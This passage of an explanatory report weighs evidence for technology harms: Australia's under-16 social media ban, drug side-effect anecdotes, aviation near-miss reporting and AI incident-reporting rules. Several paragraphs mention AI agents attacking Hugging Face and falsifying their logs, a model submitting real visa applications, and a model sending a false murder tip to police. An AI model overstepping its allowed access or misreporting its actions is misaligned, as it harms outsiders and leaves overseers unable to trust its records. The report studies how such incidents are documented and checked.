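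The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it did not become law. When the House put forward its own KIDS Act in 2026, senators complained that it had "gutted" their bill. One of their objections at a press conference in June was that the House bill ordered many studies when the government needed "to do more than just study this problem" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

### Australia's minimum age

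Australia went further. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said he began working on a ban after his wife read *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something. The federal parliament passed a national law in November 2024, which took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube must take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty.

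An editorial, *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), traces the expected benefits of an age limit to a government-commissioned study. The study found that 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, about 70% of them had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour. These findings are good reasons to want safer platforms, but they don't show how much of the harm an age limit would prevent.

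eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) gave the first official figure, which covered restrictions made by mid-December. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates, been abandoned or belonged to younger children. A child who lost an account could also open another.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the regulator's first evaluation, counted children instead. It surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026:

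| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

If the sample is representative, about 200,000 fewer children had accounts. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. Among those who still had accounts, the most common explanation was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

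An independent study by Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), found much the same after following 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use held steady among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. Teenagers tend to use social media more as they get older, so the law may have prevented an increase among younger teenagers, an effect that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

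Neither study refutes Haidt. Most Australian children kept using social media, so their mental health can't show whether stopping would help. The fall in the share who think "most kids" use it is the most interesting result for his theory, because he expects the benefits to come when a whole group leaves. eSafety plans further surveys up to two years after the law began. It will still need a comparison with similar children elsewhere, since Australian teenagers' mental health could change for other reasons.

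Britain already plans a ban like Australia's for 2027, according to Sky News' *Most Australian teens still on social media despite landmark ban* (2026), and France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards their own. According to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), Australia's government announced in June that it would double the maximum fine, and its regulator is investigating five platforms.

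### One claim, very unequal evidence

Britt's speech in February 2025 shows how easily different kinds of evidence merge. In a few minutes she cited rising emergency visits for self-harm, the leaked Instagram figure, the deaths of two children from pills bought on Snapchat, Murthy's advisory and Haidt's book. She used all of it to support the claim that young people's worsening mental health is "undeniably linked to social media", and a bill to set a minimum age of 13.

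She quoted one figure from the advisory fairly, that nearly half of adolescents say social media makes them feel worse about their bodies. Another 40% said it made no difference, and 14% said it made them feel better. The trend in emergency visits is real, but its cause is disputed. The leaked slide supports the narrower point that Meta knew it had reason to investigate body image. The deaths from pills would justify acting against drug sales even if Odgers is right about everything else.

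British MPs who raised the Momo challenge in 2019 were worried about children's safety online, much as Britt was, but they had no confirmed case. Their mistake doesn't weaken the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which is the strongest evidence here that a platform can worsen mental health. That study supports a moderate effect on students. For social media to have caused most of the rise in teenage depression, the effect would have to be much larger, and nobody has yet measured one that large.

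## How often early harm reports prove right, and how they are checked

Drug safety researchers have collected a year's new warnings and then found out what became of them, whereas histories of technology scares usually begin with warnings that failed. The researchers start from anecdotes, such as a doctor's report that a patient fell ill after taking a new medicine.

### First reports from 1963

*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) covers 52 first reports of suspected side effects from the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals. Five came from deliberate studies. The other 47 were anecdotes, many about a single patient. Venning, who worked at Britain's health department, judged how convincing each one had been when it appeared, then looked for later evidence on the doubtful ones.

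Twenty-eight of the anecdotes were convincing from the start, such as those in which a patient collapsed immediately after a dose. The other 19 needed checking, and 18 years later researchers had confirmed only seven.

Of the 47 anecdotes, 35 (74%) proved right, but only 7 of the 19 that lacked good evidence at first did (37%). The lower rate is more relevant to a lawmaker who hears a story with no records behind it. The higher rate also depends on Venning's judgement that 28 of the reports needed no follow-up.

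Some of the 12 unconfirmed reports may be true. Eight concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and the journals had published no further cases with the same drugs. The other four concerned common conditions, such as hair loss in women taking the contraceptive pill. Doctors reported more cases of hair loss, but these didn't show that the pill was the cause, because many women lose hair without taking it. Similarly, a growing list of suicides among chatbot users doesn't show that chatbots caused them, because people who don't use chatbots also die by suicide.

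One of the seven confirmed reports linked the pill to heart attacks. Researchers took seven years to verify it, and doctors did not generally accept it until 13 years after the first report. A regulator who waited for proof would have given women no warning during that time.

Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, traced the discovery of 18 important side effects and found that the first alert had almost always been an anecdote. This is consistent with the 37% figure, because most important side effects can first come to light through anecdotes even if most anecdotes don't prove right.

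### Warnings that nobody followed up

In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (2006), Loke, Price and colleagues followed up 63 suspected reactions that five journals had reported in 1997. By 2003, researchers had not examined 52 of them (83%) in any detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Those three are 5% of the reports, but the share that were correct could be much higher because so few were examined in detail. If all 52 of the remaining suspicions were correct, it would be at least 87%.

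One drug reference book added 15 of the suspected reactions anyway, and another added seven. Research had confirmed only one of the additions in each book. Printing a warning takes little effort, so including them may have been sensible, but doctors would have needed some way to tell the confirmed reaction from the rest.

Suspected harms can go unconfirmed even when they come from large collections of reports. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, examined 56 suspected reactions that researchers had found by comparing counts in databases of side effects. Other papers had cited the original studies a median of seven times, but nobody had confirmed any of the reactions. One later study found evidence against a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage. The databases also do not record how many people took each drug,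 so they cannot be used on their own to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

### Four false alarms out of 88

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner asked how often governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. They collected 88 supposed examples, mostly from critics of regulation, and accepted only four as false alarms: an American warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on food irradiation, a response to a corn disease, and a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain. For about another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled.

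Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, but their method can't show this. They started from lists of complaints that regulators had overreacted, and found that four out of 88 held up. That measures how often such complaints are right. To learn how often regulators overreact, they would have needed a sample of all regulations.

Their definition was also strict, requiring that a government had acted and that scientists had at least high confidence that the risk was absent. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism does not count, because no government restricted the vaccine, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell.

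None of these figures measures how often early reports of AI harm prove right. The patients in Venning's reports had certainly been ill, and the only question was whether a drug was responsible. An AI anecdote may describe something that never happened, as with the drone that supposedly killed its operator, which existed only in a thought experiment. Medical journals also choose which reports to print and expect clinical details, while a speaker at a private briefing need not give supporting details. Researchers could keep testing a suspicion about a drug for decades, but an AI company may replace a model before anyone has looked into a complaint about it.

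The share of AI reports that prove right could therefore be higher or lower than 37%. To estimate it, someone would have to follow up every new AI harm report from a given month.

### When one case is enough

Some drug anecdotes are convincing without a larger study. If an effect stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when they resume it, doctors call this a positive rechallenge. Venning accepted five reports on this basis, including one in which a blood pressure drug made patients produce breast milk. The test is stronger if patients sometimes get a placebo and don't know which they are taking.

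*Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes four kinds of case that can establish what caused a patient's injury or illness, even without giving the patient the drug again. A kidney stone may consist almost entirely of the drug. An injury may have a location or pattern that only the drug explains, such as a mouth ulcer where someone held an aspirin. A laboratory test may reproduce the damage. The microbe in an infected patient may match the one in a live vaccine.

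They also warn that a stone containing only a little of the drug may have begun to form for another reason, so the drug may not be the cause. Even a definitive case does not show how often a drug causes the reaction.

With AI, the nearest equivalent to a kidney stone made of the drug is a log that ties a particular model to a particular action. Such records connected OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A chatbot transcript in a suicide case is weaker evidence, because the chatbot may not have contributed to the death.

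A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than logs, as Anthropic conceded about its own incidents. Logs can also be wrong, since OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance on AI incidents that three US agencies published in October 2026. The agencies advise developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and look for the root cause.

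Investigators can also attempt a rechallenge by rerunning the same model from the same starting point, with and without the suspected cause. Anthropic did this when it replayed its model's attack with added evidence that the internet was real. To do the same for the report about the Chinese ship, investigators would need the analyst's question, the exact version of the chatbot and the documents it searched.

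A few reruns without the reported error would not disprove a report, just as a series of clean tests could not rule out blackmail. If a chatbot invents a ship's cargo in 3% of its answers, there is about a 74% chance that ten reruns would show no invented cargo.

They would also have to rule out other causes. A person might have been using the agent's account, or an outsider might have planted instructions in a web page the agent read. Coincidence is easiest to exclude when both the exposure and the harm are rare. Venning was convinced by five patients who developed an unusual kidney disorder after taking degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic. Five cases of hair loss among women on the pill would have been much weaker evidence, because both are common.

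### How aviation handles close calls

In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about their approach and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976, the United States has had a confidential system for reporting such close calls. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes the names before adding them to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, does not learn who wrote them. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days, though the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

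A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Airlines must notify it immediately, and its investigators can take the wreckage and the flight recorders. They look for the cause and leave legal liability to the courts, which cannot admit the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The confidential reports are leads for further study. NASA does not verify the events in most of them, and it warns that their number cannot be used to measure how common a problem is.

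The October guidance on AI adopts part of this system by giving developers a channel for reporting near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one. But Hoefer points out that a candid report may also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. Companies therefore have a reason to write cautiously or not report at all.

Confidentiality could encourage AI companies to report more. Aviation also uses confidential reporting, but its investigators can seize the flight recorder. An AI company writes the report and keeps the records that could contradict it. If governments promised confidentiality without gaining access to those records, the public might learn less than it does now.

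### Four sets of reporting rules

In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one on the department's website. The department processed none of the applications, and the model had not compromised the department's systems.

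The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, described these and other incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that anyone at Anthropic had any. On the same day, 9 October, the task force announced that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately. It said this was "not optional" but named no penalty (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

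The task force's demand is much broader than the laws it joins:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees the report | Duty to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | "Critical safety incident", narrowly defined | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, an authority such as the police | The office must review reports but need not investigate |
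| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No duty to investigate |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident", such as a death or serious damage to property | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The AI Office may investigate but need not |
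| White House demand, October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models, with no definition | Immediately | Federal officials, who were still designing the process that month | None stated |

California's definition of a critical safety incident usually requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents did that, but the visa applications certainly would not qualify. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met the definition, which Illinois will also use from January.

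The European definition covers incidents that lead to a death "directly or indirectly", which might include a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. It is less clear whether it covers the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no death or known serious damage. The European Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act gives companies five days to report a serious breach.

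OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. The Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. None of the four sets of rules requires an outsider to check a company's report against its logs, but the Office has decided to try in this case.

Deadlines that start at discovery also do little to speed up discovery. Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police website in July, Anthropic found it in late September, and the police heard in early October. Most of the delay came before a 15-day deadline would have started running. Under such a deadline, a company that rarely searches its records would have less to report and would break no rule by finding incidents late.

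A company that discovers an incident has to choose between reporting quickly and reporting accurately. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion a month after discovering it, by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised for waiting to finish its own investigation before sharing preliminary findings. But early findings can be wrong, as Hugging Face's first guesses about its intruder were. A sensible rule would require a quick notice, marked as preliminary, and a fuller report later.

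The White House may already have softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that at a mid-November meeting the task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months if they reported incidents voluntarily. This needs better confirmation because Emergent is a software company, relied on one unnamed official, and dates the meeting both to a Thursday and to 14 November, which was a Saturday.

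### How much proof policy needs

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI laws should be based on a scientific understanding of AI's risks. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also want more openness from developers and better monitoring of harm after release. They propose that governments agree in advance which findings should trigger which policies, so that they can respond quickly when evidence arrives.

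In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are new or hard to measure leave little evidence at first, and companies control much of it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and his colleagues therefore think regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so.

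Both groups want governments to make companies disclose more, so they agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. They differ over what to do while the evidence is missing. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about laws that miss the real problem, while Casper and colleagues worry more about companies that benefit from everyone else's ignorance.

The drug safety evidence supports both views. The 13-year delay over heart attacks and the pill is the kind that Casper and his colleagues fear. But 12 of Venning's 19 doubtful reports were still unconfirmed after 18 years, so a government that restricted a drug after every such report would often have done so without good reason. Neither example counts against requiring records and incident reports, which is much less burdensome than a ban and would help to show whether a ban was needed.

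### When to act on an unverified report

A simple calculation can show when a government or company should act before it knows whether a report is true. Suppose a contractor warns an AI company that the company's hacking tests can reach the open internet. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the warning is right. If it is, another week of testing would do $5 million of damage to outsiders on average. Pausing for a week to check would cost $200,000.

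The expected damage from continuing is 10% of $5 million, or $500,000. Pausing would cost $200,000, so the company should pause even though the report is probably wrong. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the report is right is above 4% ($200,000 divided by $5 million), or above 8% if pausing would prevent only half the damage. But because the damage falls on outsiders, a company that counted only its own costs would keep testing, which is a reason for a law that requires it to stop.

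A more drastic response needs more proof. Suppose ending the tests for good would cost $50 million, and would prevent $60 million of damage if the fault were real and nobody could repair it. Ending them would be worth the cost only if the chance of such a fault were above 83%, which one unverified report can't establish.

In January 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole US population. The previous flu pandemic, in 1968, had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent a loss of that size, the programme was worth its cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5%, even without counting the lives saved. Officials had reason to think the chance was higher, because they believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a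 major epidemic.

The epidemic never came, and the programme, which vaccinated 40 million people, led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Officials rejected this because the 1957 pandemic had spread before most of the vaccine reached patients. Their objection was serious, but at a 3.5% risk the case for buying vaccine was much stronger than the case for injecting it, because the government could store unused doses but could not undo an injection.

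Multiplying a possible loss by its probability is an unreliable way to weigh a report when the loss is enormous. If a report is taken as a sign of human extinction, even a one-in-a-million chance can seem to justify almost any restriction. An opponent can reply that the restriction might delay a cure that would save millions of lives, and multiply that loss by an equally uncertain probability. The result depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody has measured, so a politician who relies on it needs evidence of how large the harm would be, as well as evidence that the report is true.
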